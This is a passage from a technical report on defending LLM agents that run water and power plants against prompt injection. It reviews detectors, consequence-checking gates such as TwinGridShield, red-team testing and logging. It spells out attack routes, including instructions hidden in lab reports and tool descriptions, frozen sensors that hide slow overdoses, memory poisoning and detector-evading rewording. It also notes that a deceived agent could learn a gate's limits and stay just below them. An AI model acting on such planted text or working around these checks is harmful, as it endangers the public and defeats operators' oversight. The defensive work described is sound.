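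CaMeL's results vary the most. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks while completing about as many tasks as an undefended agent. When Wen and colleagues reran it, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before. They attribute the drop in completed tasks to CaMeL's rigid plans, though the small model they used may also have struggled to write correct programs.

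In ORBIT, 45.2% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL. This may be partly because 15 of the scenarios put the malicious instruction in the user's own request, which CaMeL is designed to trust. In both reruns, the testers were promoting a rival design. Kashyap and colleagues add that a company would have to rebuild an existing agent's control software to use CaMeL, while Argus attaches to an agent that is already running.

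Argus's results also depended on the model. Across four models, Argus reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28.6 percentage points and the share of completed tasks by 0.7 points. With Claude Opus 4.7, which resisted most attacks without Argus, the attack success rate fell from 8.1% to zero. Six scenarios targeted Argus's rules, and half of those attacks still succeeded with each of the other three models.

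Ying and colleagues report that attacks on AgentVisor, mostly hand-written, succeeded 0.65% of the time on average, and that task completion fell by 1.45%. AgentSys was tested against harder attacks, in which another model rewrote the malicious text after each failure. The overall attack success rate rose from 0.8% to 2.1%, and reached 6.9% in the banking tasks. The banking result may be a better guide to plant operation than the average, because in both settings a wrong value does immediate harm even when the agent has chosen the right tool.

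### Detectors that look for malicious text

Adding a detector is much easier than redesigning the agent, because the detector only has to inspect text on its way to the model. The NSA recommends looking for hidden instructions in tool outputs but warns that security products made for MCP are still immature.

Detectors often do well in tests that reuse a fixed set of attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that many of these attacks contain the same tags and phrases, which a detector can recognise without identifying the text's purpose. A real attacker can change the wording until the attack gets through, which security researchers call an adaptive attack.

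*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported rates near zero. The attacks came from automated search, machine learning and a competition with more than 500 people.

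Two of the defences marked certain text for the model or repeated the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request did not protect against this attack, because the agent was still trying to fulfil that request.

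Other studies have found similar weaknesses in defences. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect prompt injection in 2025 and bypassed each one more than half the time. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks reduced the detection rate of existing jailbreak detectors to almost zero. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) still describes text-based defences as vulnerable to adaptive attacks, although they appear robust against fixed ones.

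*PIShield* (2025), however, describes a detector that missed few attacks on four benchmarks, even when its developers optimised the malicious text to evade it. The developers suggest that text altered enough to escape the detector may also lose its effect on the model. But they designed those attacks themselves, and Nasr and colleagues showed that such results often don't hold when other people mount stronger attacks.

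Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full knowledge of the model. Someone who can send the utility only one delivery note a month has far fewer chances to try an attack. But if the utility used a publicly available detector, the attacker could practise on a private copy and send the note only once it passed.

DataSentinel also raised false alarms in 20.9% of harmless runs. At a similar rate, a plant would have to recheck about one in five ordinary maintenance notes, and staff might start releasing flagged notes without reading them.

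Separating reading from acting depends less on how the attacker words the text. In CaMeL, ordinary software prevents the reading model from calling a tool, whatever the text says. The evidence is less certain for AgentSys and AgentVisor, which rely partly on a model's judgement. Their developers put far less effort into attacking them than Nasr and colleagues put into their attacks, so their low attack success rates may not hold against stronger attacks.

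A plant can still use a detector to catch crude attacks and warn staff that someone is trying to insert instructions, but it shouldn't treat the detector as a reason to give an agent write access.

### A false number in a typed field

A typed field can stop an instruction but not a false number. The reading model accurately reads 0.2 from the altered laboratory report, and the program adds 0.6. Rostamzadeh and colleagues call this "data tampering", when a tool returns false data in a valid format.

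A hidden instruction can also make the reading model return a false number, even though that model has no tools. The report might correctly give the level as 0.8 but contain an instruction for any AI reader to return 0.2. It would be safer for the laboratory to send the result in a fixed position in a data file, so that ordinary software could read it without a language model.

Labels can help if the utility is willing to give up some automation. The table compares a number field alone with a rule that values from outside sources cannot set the dose.

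| Attack | Number field only | Number field and label rule |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor's note contains an order to raise the dose | Stops the order | Stops the order |
| The laboratory's report gives a false level | Passes the false number | Stops it, but also stops the assistant from acting on true reports |
| The weather server's description tells the model to add 0.5 | Passes, because the planning model reads the description | Passes, because the 0.5 appears to come from the plan |
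| The sensor manufacturer's server reports 0.4 too low | Passes the false number | Passes if the utility has listed the sensor as a trusted source |

Labels record where a number came from, but they don't show whether it is true. The utility has to trust some source for the assistant to set doses, and an attacker who controls that source can still choose the dose within the permitted limits.

The laboratory's report can still be useful under the stricter rule, because a low result could start a playbook that takes its own readings. Someone who altered the report could then influence when the playbook ran but not the dose it set.

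## Checking the physical consequence of each command before release

A consequence check is a deterministic test of what a proposed command would do to the process. Ordinary software runs the test after the agent chooses a command and before the equipment receives it. The check is designed for an agent that could propose any well-formed command at any moment. The software releases a command only if the predicted result stays within limits the plant's engineers have set.

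The check doesn't depend on what caused a bad command. For example, an altered laboratory report might lead the dosing assistant to add 0.6 milligrams per litre of chlorine to water that already contains 0.8. The check predicts a total of 1.4 and rejects the command, even though the report contained no instruction that a filter could detect. It would also reject the command if the 0.6 came from a hidden instruction, a poisoned tool description or a mistake by the model.

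### Runtime enforcement and shielding

Checking each command before release is a form of runtime enforcement, in which one program monitors another and blocks any action that breaks a policy. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) applies this method to language-model agents on power grids and cites Schneider's 2000 work on enforceable policies.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted the method to controllers that learn by trial and error. Their "shield" is a program computed in advance from safety rules and a simplified model of the surroundings. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action the learner has chosen. A rule may concern a single state (a water tank must never hold less than one litre) or timing (a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens).

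A shield has to predict far enough ahead to intervene while there is still time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. A check that predicted the car's position only one second ahead would approve every command until it was too late to brake. Chlorine dosing has a milder form of this problem. If treated water takes an hour to reach the sensor, the check has to account for the chlorine already on its way as well as the latest reading.

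### How TwinGridShield decides

TwinGridShield (Rafy, August 2026) sits between an LLM agent and a grid's control software. The paper assumes that the attacker can write text into the agent's context and knows the format of every command, but cannot reach the equipment directly. The agent also has no credentials for the equipment. In one example, a tampered work order instructs the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The command is correctly formed, but it could cut off part of the grid or overload another line.

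1. The agent chooses from a closed list of four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect part of the load at one point, or do nothing. The gate rejects unknown targets and out-of-range numbers.
2. The gate applies the command to a read-only snapshot of the grid, so nothing real changes.
3. It calculates the new flow on every line with a DC power flow, a standard simplification that covers active power and leaves out voltage.
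4. It compares the predicted state with the safe set, which is the collection of all states that meet the engineers' limits.
5. It releases the command if the predicted state is in the safe set. Otherwise nothing happens to the grid, and a list of the broken limits goes to an operator or to a separately certified controller.

In a DC power flow, the flow on a line is

flow = b × (θ₁ − θ₂)

where b measures how easily the line carries power and θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends. Two identical lines side by side therefore share the load equally. If they carry 120 megawatts between them and each has a rating of 100, opening one would put all 120 on the other, and the gate refuses. At a quieter hour, with 90 megawatts in total, the gate would release the same command.

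A state belongs to the safe set S if the grid stays connected, every line is within its rating, every generator is within its range, and the disconnected load is within two limits, one for all customers and one for critical ones. With x as the current state, a as the proposed command and f̂ as the model's prediction, the release rule is

G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and f̂(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

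The gate releases the command only when G is 1. Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S, under three assumptions:

- every request to the equipment passes through the gate;
- the equipment carries out only released commands;
- the model exactly predicts the quantities that define S.

The proof takes only a few lines, because if an exact prediction is inside S, the real state is too. Making the assumptions true is harder. At the water utility, the first assumption would fail if the assistant could also change the dose through a general-purpose SCADA tool that bypassed the check. The third never holds exactly for real equipment.

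*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a similar gate and notes that the guarantee covers only what the system authorises. The agent can still recommend a refused command in its reply, and an operator could carry it out by hand.

### Results on a small test grid

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard model grid with 14 connection points, five generators and 20 lines. Each of the 1,000 trials used one command and a slightly different load, and half of the trials represented an attack.

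A random program, rather than a language model, proposed the commands. Rafy configured it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time under attack and 6% of the time otherwise. It made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 attack trials, but that rate results from the program's settings and does not indicate how often planted text would deceive a real model.

| Check before release | Unsafe commands released, 500 attack trials | Unsafe commands released, 500 ordinary trials |
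|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 40 |
| Command format only | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

The format check stopped nothing, because every unsafe command was well formed. The text filter detected blunt overrides and role-play but missed disguised instructions and poisoned procedures. It also released all 40 unsafe commands in the ordinary trials, because those trials contained no malicious text to detect. TwinGridShield released every safe command in the ordinary trials, and 95% of its checks took less than half a millisecond.

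The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the same DC model, with the same limits, both labelled each command as safe or unsafe and decided whether to release it. The gate could therefore disagree with the labels only if the software had a bug. Rafy describes the result as a test that the program follows its own rules. The line ratings were also invented for the experiment.

### When the model of the grid is wrong

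Rafy's second experiment is more informative. The gate kept its original model, but the labels marking commands as safe or unsafe came from a grid whose loads or line ratings differed from that model. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate accepted.

| Size of the error | Load at each point wrong by up to this much | Every line rating lower than the model's by this much |
|---|---|---|
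| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Wrong ratings did more damage because they all erred in the same direction, while random load errors partly cancelled each other out. An attacker who forged load readings would choose errors that add up, so 5.63% is probably too low a figure for deliberate falsification.

In the two-line example, suppose hot weather has reduced each line's real rating from 100 to 80 megawatts and nobody has updated the model. If the lines carry 90 megawatts in total, the gate allows one to open, and the other overloads. A safety margin of 20% would have prevented this, because the gate would have used 80 megawatts as the limit. But the same margin would also block the command on a cool day when the remaining line could carry 90 safely. Rafy leaves the choice of margin to the grid's operators and also recommends checking that measurements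 are fresh.

The study tests only single commands, not a series of commands planned by an attacker. It also doesn't test voltage limits, failures that spread from line to line, or outdated information about which lines are connected.

### Gates in laboratories, buildings and chemical plants

Other developers have built gates for motors, air handlers and process equipment. Some of these gates compare each command with fixed limits, which is simpler than predicting its effect.

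*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma et al., 2026) describes an agent at an X-ray research facility that can move motors. Before any motor command goes out, server code checks position limits, limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and how long the motor will run. The researchers tested four models on a simulated controller, giving each 50 dangerous requests. None of the 200 trials produced an unsafe command when code enforced the checks, but 15 did when the same rules were written only in the prompt. Nine of those 15 were single moves across more than half the motor's range. Every request should have been refused, so the test doesn't show how many legitimate moves the checks would block.

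*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested a similar layer on a real air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. For each command, the layer checks whether the agent may change that setpoint, whether the value is in range, and whether a person has recently changed something. It then limits the size of the step, the change per hour and the cumulative change, and enforces a waiting time between changes.

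In 14 runs without an attacker, the layer received 61 commands and refused 25. Of the refused commands, 15 named a setpoint that the agent was not allowed to change in that run, 9 exceeded the cumulative limit, and 1 was too large a step. The agent was still able to bring the air to its target in 12 of the runs.

Two laboratory systems show how narrow such protection can be. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a coating machine. An interlock that blocks a button on the operator's panel also blocks the equivalent call from the agent. However, the safety layer has no model of the coating process, and its developers have not tested it against deliberate attack. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter that simulates each control script for a trapped-ion experiment before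 authorising it. The filter covers only the devices that an operator has declared, and its designers assumed that the agent might make mistakes but would not be hostile.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) uses fixed rules to authorise a robot command, reject it, or defer it when critical information is missing. A plant could similarly defer commands when a sensor is offline. However, a language model helps identify the hazards that the rules consider, so text that causes the model to overlook a hazard might still get an unsafe command authorised.

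### Does predicting the result improve the outcome?

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) used a simulated chemical plant to compare several checks. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent tried to keep the plant running despite one or more faults, such as a failed pump or a leaking drum. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the scenarios.

One check copied the plant's state, ran the copy forward for 30 minutes with the proposed command, and tested whether it fully recovered. Another applied written rules that required each command to cite measurements from a trusted record and follow the operating procedure. The model's own diagnosis did not count as evidence. The table shows how many scenarios ended with a plant stop.

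| Check on each command | GPT-5 nano, deciding every 5 minutes | GPT-5 nano, deciding mainly at new alarms | Mistral 7B, same | Llama 3.2 3B, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 15 |
| 30-minute simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Written rules | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Written rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Simulation helped most when GPT-5 nano acted often, which gave it more chances to make things worse. In the other columns it made little difference, and asking the same model for a second opinion sometimes made results worse. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination once, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. The copy used for checking also matched the simulated plant perfectly, which no model of a real plant would.

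Simulation also slowed decisions, raising the average time from 8 to 118 seconds when GPT-5 nano responded to alarms. The researchers paused the plant's clock during each decision. A two-minute delay is acceptable for a chlorine correction but too long for many faults in a running plant.

The 18 stops without an agent show that refusing a command is not always safe. When no proposal would fully restore the plant, the simulation check could release the best one if it was better than doing nothing.

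### What a gate lets through

A command can be within every limit and still be wrong. In one of the chemical plant scenarios, a drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking. The agent lowered the drum's level setpoint to a permitted value, which drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. The setpoint had passed a range check because the range did not depend on whether the drum was leaking.

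Harm can also build up over a series of commands, and a gate that keeps no record of earlier commands cannot detect this. When a vent in the same plant lost capacity, the agent repeatedly reduced the feed and changed the pressure setpoint. These steps gradually upset the balance between the reactor and the distillation column, and the plant stopped after almost four hours, by which time the original fault was gone. *SafetyDrift* (2026) calls the same pattern in software agents "safety drift".

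The attacker may also control the measurements that the gate uses. A gate that relied on the sensor manufacturer's server, whose readings are 0.4 too low, would predict a level of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and release the correction, raising the true level to 1.2.

A gate can check only the commands it receives. If the chlorine is too low but a forged reading shows a higher level, the assistant proposes no change, and the gate has nothing to block.

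### An hourly limit and a daily total for chlorine

The water utility could replace the single daily limit on its assistant with a check in the dosing server. The server reads the current level L from the utility's own sensor, adds the proposed correction d, and predicts a new level of L + d. It releases the command if

- the predicted level is between 0.5 and 1.0 milligrams per litre;
- corrections over the past hour add up to no more than 0.1;
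- corrections over the past 24 hours add up to no more than 0.3.

The first condition stops both the altered laboratory report, which leads to a predicted level of 1.4, and the weather server's instruction, which leads to 1.3. The other two conditions matter when the first fails.

If an attacker has frozen the utility's sensor at 0.8 and planted text makes the assistant add 0.05 every 15 minutes, the server predicts 0.85 every time, so the first condition never blocks the command. The results after one day, ignoring the chlorine that the water uses up, would be as follows.

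| Conditions in force | Most the assistant can add in a day | True level after a day |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted level only | 96 × 0.05 = 4.8 | The safety system stops the pump above 4, after about 16 hours |
| Predicted level and hourly limit | 24 × 0.1 = 2.4 | 3.2 |
| All three | 0.3 | 1.1 |

With only the hourly limit, the assistant could cause a large overdose by the next morning, and with only the daily total, it could use its whole allowance within minutes. With both, the level would not reach 4 until the eleventh day, which leaves time for a hand-held test to reveal the error.

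The daily total should always cover the previous 24 hours, not the calendar day. If it reset at midnight, the assistant could add 0.3 between 9 p.m. and midnight and another 0.3 by 3 a.m., for a rise of 0.6 in six hours.

The server also has to apply the check to commands that affect chlorine indirectly. If the dosing pump adds 80 grams of chlorine an hour to a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, the water contains 0.8 milligrams per litre. Halving the flow doubles the concentration to 1.6 milligrams per litre, but a limit that counted only dose corrections would record no change.

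These conditions can also block a necessary correction. If the chlorine really falls to 0.2, the first condition requires a correction of at least 0.3 and the second allows at most 0.1, so no command can pass and the water stays unsafe.

*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this deadlock on a simulated power grid that started with overloaded lines. A gate that accepted only commands ending in a fully safe state recovered the grid in none of 21 runs. The paper's gate accepted any command that overloaded no new line and made no existing overload more than about 5% worse, and it recovered the grid in all 21.

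Gates that checked the total overload managed nine at most. The total can fall even when one line gets dangerously worse. If two overloads of 10 become 19 and 0.1, for example, the total falls from 20 to 19.1. An attacker could also use the 5% allowance repeatedly, and after 15 steps an overload could be 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1 times its original size.

For chlorine, the rule would let the assistant raise a low level towards the permitted range in steps of 0.1. After three corrections, the level would reach 0.5 and the assistant would have used up its daily total, so an operator would have to make the remaining corrections.

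Cumulative limits always make an agent somewhat less useful. In the air-handling plant, the 3-degree limit on changes to the supply-air setpoint let the chamber warm by only about half a degree, slightly less than Joo and Kim had asked the agent for. The agent also learned the limits from its refused commands. A deceived agent could do the same and then stay just below the limits, which is a reason to stop a run after several refusals. Joo and Kim's layer stopped the run after five in a row.

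### Sensors and interlocks outside the agent's reach

A gate needs at least one measurement that someone attacking the agent cannot change. The utility would need a sensor from a different manufacturer, wired to its own controller with no MCP server in between. In the example with readings 0.4 too low, this sensor would show the true 0.8, so the gate would predict 1.2 and block the command. The server could also block all corrections while two sensors differ by more than 0.1.

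A simpler precaution is to compare each prediction with the next reading. This would expose a sensor frozen at 0.8, because its reading would not rise after the first correction. It would not expose the manufacturer's server, whose false readings still respond to every dose, so the comparison cannot replace a second sensor.

Zhou and colleagues' results depend on this separation, since their gate took its data directly from the simulator, which they assumed the attacker could not touch. In 60 runs with malicious prompts or false observations, no attack left the grid worse off than inaction would have, or led to a false report that the grid had recovered. An attack that only kept the agent from fixing the grid did not count as a success.

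Hatami and colleagues argue more generally that detectors are not enough to protect AI agents in physical systems, and that trust should be based on where data comes from and on physics.

Hard-wired interlocks add protection that does not depend on the gate's software or its model of the process. A flow switch can cut power to the chlorine pump whenever the water stops moving. The utility can also install a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose at normal flow. Both measures work even if the attacker controls the agent, the gate and every sensor server.

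In the simulated chemical plant, a fault made one pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low, and the ordinary controllers acted on that reading. The simulation gave the interlocks the true pressure, so the fault did not affect them. A real interlock relies on its own sensor, which can fail and needs regular testing. An interlock may also command a valve to open fully when a fault prevents the valve from doing so.

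A command that a PLC accepts may have no lasting effect, partly because of control logic and interlocks. In 137 of 240 runs in *PLCBench*, attacking agents changed a variable that the process used. They failed to produce the sustained physical condition they were aiming for in 62 of those runs but succeeded in the other 75, so a plant shouldn't rely on its process to counteract a bad command.

When a working interlock stops the chlorine pump, it prevents an overdose but leaves the water that follows undisinfected. The utility therefore needs a low-chlorine alarm that the assistant cannot silence and an operator who can take over the dosing by hand.

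## Testing the defences, watching the agent and recovering control

The water utility's dosing assistant now has narrow permissions, a check on every dose and an independent sensor that the assistant cannot alter. The utility should attack these controls itself before relying on them. It also needs to detect attacks that get through and be able to run the plant without the assistant.

### From a simulator to a pilot

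CISA and its partners advise plants to begin on equipment set up for testing, where simple tests let engineers try many versions quickly. Plants should then move to realistic systems with real hardware, and only afterwards to production. In Phase 5 of SENTINEL, their proposed method for choosing defences, Hatami and colleagues also recommend starting a pilot with non-critical equipment. The utility could proceed as follows.

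1. Testers connect the real assistant, with its real prompts and tools, to a simulator or digital twin (a software copy of the plant that can follow live data). The simulator must keep the true chlorine level separate from the level the sensors report, because otherwise it cannot represent a lying tool server.
2. On a hardware testbed, a real PLC and pump dose a tank of water that nobody drinks. This can reveal sensor delays, control logic that overwrites a command and interlocks that fail, all of which a simulator may leave out.
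3. In a pilot, the assistant controls a small side stream that flows back to the start of the treatment works. Testers now plant only instructions that would do no harm if they worked, such as raising the dose by 0.01 milligrams per litre.

Hatami and colleagues recommend testing each defence alone and then all of them together, including during several simultaneous attacks and when computing power is short. CISA and its partners warn against exposing production data in test systems, so testers should make up the emails and laboratory reports they use.

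Many plants will probably need outside help to run exercises in which a team simulates an attack on industrial systems. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, and only 21% said their organisations ran such exercises.

### Attacking every path

The utility's map shows ten paths from outside sources to a write tool, or twelve if the assistant keeps notes between sessions. Testers should attack each path with false facts as well as hidden instructions. They should also act as a tool provider, changing a tool's description after approval or returning readings that are 0.4 too low. They should test memory by planting text in one session and looking for its effect in a later one.

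Testers need to know the defences and keep changing their attacks to get around them, which is how Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the defences they tested. The utility's testers should therefore know that the dosing server allows corrections of at most 0.1 an hour and 0.3 a day.

For each trial, testers should record what happened to the water and which tools the assistant called. The table shows the expected results of two attacks over 24 hours, ignoring the chlorine that the water uses up.

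| | Weather server's poisoned description | Frozen sensor and a planted instruction to keep adding 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tool calls | 1 | 96 |
| Calls that the dosing server releases | 0 | 6 |
| Highest true chlorine level | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Within the permitted range of 0.5 to 1.0? | Yes | No |

Both attacks fool the model, but only the second affects the water. A score based on tool calls alone would miss that difference, as well as an attack that keeps the assistant from correcting a low level.

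The tests should also cover normal operation. A dosing server that refused every command would pass every attack test, so testers need to measure how often the assistant can restore a level that really is too low.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts on one path and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability p of success, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

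(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The result is therefore good evidence that the success rate is below about 1%. It is not evidence that the rate is zero, and a rate of 1% can still be dangerous. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts at that rate, the probability of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
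|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | More than 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The first row matters because a team might spread 300 trials over ten paths. Each path would then get only 30, and the team could easily miss a weakness in one of them.

When testers adapt an attack, the trials aren't independent, because each attempt builds on the last. It is better to let testers adapt freely until they run out of ideas, then run 300 fresh trials with a fixed, varied set of their best attacks. Repeating one text 300 times would measure only that text. The bound applies to attacks like those in the set, so a cleverer attacker may still do better. If an attack succeeds, the utility should repair the weakness and restart the count.

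Only a simulator makes so many trials practical, because 300 one-day trials on real equipment would take most of a year. In a simulator, the model's computing time is probably the main limit. If the assistant makes 96 calls in each simulated day and each call takes five seconds, a trial lasts eight minutes and 300 trials take 40 hours. Testers can then use the hardware testbed to repeat the few attacks that came closest to causing harm.

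The utility should repeat the tests after any change of model, tool or prompt. A newer model can be worse at resisting poisoned tool descriptions, as Mistral Large 3 was, and clearer instructions can make results worse, as they did for Gemini in the robot-arm tests.

Phase 6 of SENTINEL covers this continuing work. Hatami and colleagues list four reasons to revise a defence: its detection rate falls below an acceptable level, someone reports a new attack or vulnerable component, the plant changes, or an incident reveals a gap. They allow some automation for small changes, such as adjusting an alarm threshold, but call for full testing of a new design.

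### Choosing defences that a plant can use

Before any of these tests, in Phase 3 of SENTINEL, the designer compares possible defences by how well they detect attacks, how much computing power and upkeep they need, how hard they are to install, what private data they expose and what they cost. The designer first rejects any defence that is too slow or needs too much computing power, then ranks the rest by weighted scores. Hatami and colleagues give no standard weights, so two teams could rank the same defences differently.

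Phase 4 arranges the chosen defences in four tiers. The perimeter tier rejects bad inputs, such as messages without a valid signature. The detection tier looks for attacks that get past the perimeter, with quick checks near the equipment and slower ones on larger computers. The response tier can alert an operator, withdraw permission to use a tool or disconnect the agent from the equipment. The adaptation tier updates the other three tiers.

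A response can itself cause harm. If a detector at the utility stopped the chlorine pump at every suspicious email, anyone who could send an email could interrupt disinfection. Hatami and colleagues require that a response leave the process in a safe state and preserve evidence.

### The ANCHOR-Grid case

Hatami and colleagues illustrate the method with ANCHOR-Grid, a system for checking that data in a digital twin of a power grid comes from real equipment. In one scenario, an attacker inserts a fake substation twin that shows normal operation while the real substation is overloaded. An operator or a future AI agent that relied on the twin would not know anything was wrong.

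The defence uses the mains frequency, which is nominally 60 hertz in the United States but constantly drifts by up to about 0.02 hertz. The drift is the same everywhere on a grid, and nobody can predict it exactly. *ANCHOR-Grid* (2025), also from Binghamton University, describes the check as follows.

1. A sensor records the frequency once a second, typically for ten seconds.
2. The device attaches these values to its message, along with a signature that software computes from the message and the frequency.
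3. The server compares the values with its own record for the same ten seconds. It rejects the message if the correlation is below 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.
4. The server recomputes the signature and rejects the message if anything in it has changed.

The researchers built the frequency sensor from a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. In a 20-minute recording, its readings correlated above 0.9 with those of a precision instrument, except when they deliberately disturbed the signal. They built a virtual grid with a substation, solar panels, wind turbines and a small factory in Unreal Engine 5, software for making video games. They also simulated the attacks and network faults.

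| Test condition | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| One forged message per 500 genuine ones | 99.8% |
| One forged message per 50 genuine ones | 97.5% |
| Replay of a frequency signature 5 seconds old | 94% |
| Replay of a frequency signature 120 seconds old | 98.5% |
| 5% noise added to the frequency data | 96.5% |
| 20% noise added | 88% |
| Network delay of 200 milliseconds | 95% |
| 5% of messages lost | 90% |
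| Large variations in network delay | 88% |

The paper also states that replayed and fake signals never correlated above 0.7. That is hard to reconcile with the replay results, because a threshold of 0.8 should then have caught every replay.

The check takes seconds, which is fast enough to validate a digital twin but too slow for a protection relay.

False alarms rose from 0.2% of genuine messages in the first test to 1.5% in the second. The rate reached 3% when the network lost 5% of messages, and 4% when delays varied widely. Even at 0.2%, a sensor that sent a message every ten seconds would cause about 17 false alarms a day from its 8,640 messages. Hatami and colleagues warn that false alarms can lead to unnecessary interventions and leave operators less aware of the state of the grid, but neither paper measured these effects.

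Hatami and colleagues conclude that detection alone should not determine what the equipment does. Plausible false data may get past a detector, and they argue that many detectors are also slow, need frequent retraining and raise too many false alarms for automatic action. They would rely instead on where the data came from and whether it agrees with a physical signal that an attacker cannot easily forge.

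The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that a cheap sensor can follow the mains frequency and that the check catches most forged messages in a simulation. They did not compare a plant that trusted a detector with one that used physical evidence, and they involved no LLM agent or MCP tool. Hatami and colleagues describe the case as "grounded in a real-world smart grid deployment", which overstates what the tests covered, and they report no pilot in an operating grid. The case study also uses SENTINEL's phase numbers differently.

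ANCHOR-Grid also misses some forgeries and rejects some genuine messages, which are both errors that its designers criticise in other detectors. The tests assumed that the attacker had the system's keys but not the frequency values in each message. However, an attacker with a power socket on the same grid could measure the frequency.

Like any signature, this one can be attached to false data. Detecting false readings from the sensor manufacturer's server would require the sensor to sign each reading before the server received it. Even then, a faulty or tampered-with sensor could sign a wrong value.

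### A thousand false alarms for one attack

The stronger case against automatic action comes from arithmetic. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 tool calls a day, a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and one real attack occurs every 100 days. Over those 100 days, the detector produces about

1,000 × 100 × 0.01 = 1,000 false alarms

Even if the detector never misses an attack, only about one in a thousand of its alarms is real. An operator would get ten false alarms a day and could easily start dismissing them. If each alarm stopped the dosing automatically, the interruptions would probably do more harm than the attacks.

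For this reason, CISA and its partners advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. To have only one false alarm per attack, the utility would need a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Limiting the alarm to proposed dose changes is more realistic. If the assistant proposes one every 15 minutes, it makes 96 such calls a day, and the detector would raise about one false alarm a day. The utility could log the detector's other results for later review. It would still need regular hand-held tests, because an attack that kept the assistant from acting would produce no dose changes to inspect.

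The sooner staff notice an attack, the less harm it can do. With the daily limit of 0.3 in force, the frozen-sensor attack would raise the chlorine level from 0.8 to 1.1 in a day and to 2.9 in a week. Christopher reports that organisations detected nearly half of their industrial incidents within 24 hours and another 14% in two to seven days. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* that detection had slowed by the next year's survey.

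### Tracing a command back to its cause

CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's inputs, outputs and timestamps. The utility needs more detailed logs than this to trace a physical action back to the sentence or tool that caused it.

| What to log | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|
| All text in the context at each tool call, with its source and time of arrival | Which emails, reports and notes the model had read |
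| Every tool description and its hash | Whether a provider had changed one |
| Every tool call and reply, with the server's identity | Which tool supplied a number |
| Every change to memory, and the session that made it | Whether the cause arrived days earlier |
| The model's version, standing instructions and settings | How to reproduce the conditions |
| Each approval and what the screen showed | Whether the approver saw the real command |
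| The dosing server's decision, prediction and sensor readings | Why it released the command |
| The value the PLC applied and an independent chlorine reading | What happened to the water |

The systems that keep these records need synchronised clocks, and each command should carry the same identifier from the model to the PLC. Neither the assistant nor any tool server should be able to edit the log. Staff should be careful about asking another LLM to analyse the log, because it contains the attacker's text.

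Suppose a technician measures chlorine at 1.1. The PLC's record shows six increases of 0.05, each with an identifier that matches a tool call. For each call, the context included a note from the assistant's memory about raising the dose gradually. The memory log shows that the assistant saved the note nine days earlier, after reading an email from the maintenance contractor.

This shows that the model had read the note, but not that the note caused the increases. Staff can test whether it did by replaying the calls in the simulator, with and without the note. A single replay proves little, because an LLM's output is usually partly random. If the model raised the dose in 15 of 20 replays with the note and in none of 20 without it, the note would almost certainly be the cause.

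### Taking back control

The first step is to stop the assistant from writing, without switching off the equipment it controls. The dosing server can reject the assistant's token while the PLC and pump keep running. Staff must also cancel queued commands and any playbooks the assistant has started.

The PLC will keep using the last setpoint it received, which may be the attacker's. An operator should therefore measure the chlorine by hand and enter a safe dose straight away. The operator also has to check for half-finished changes. If the assistant had halved the water flow and was about to halve the chlorine feed, cutting the assistant off between the two commands would double the chlorine concentration.

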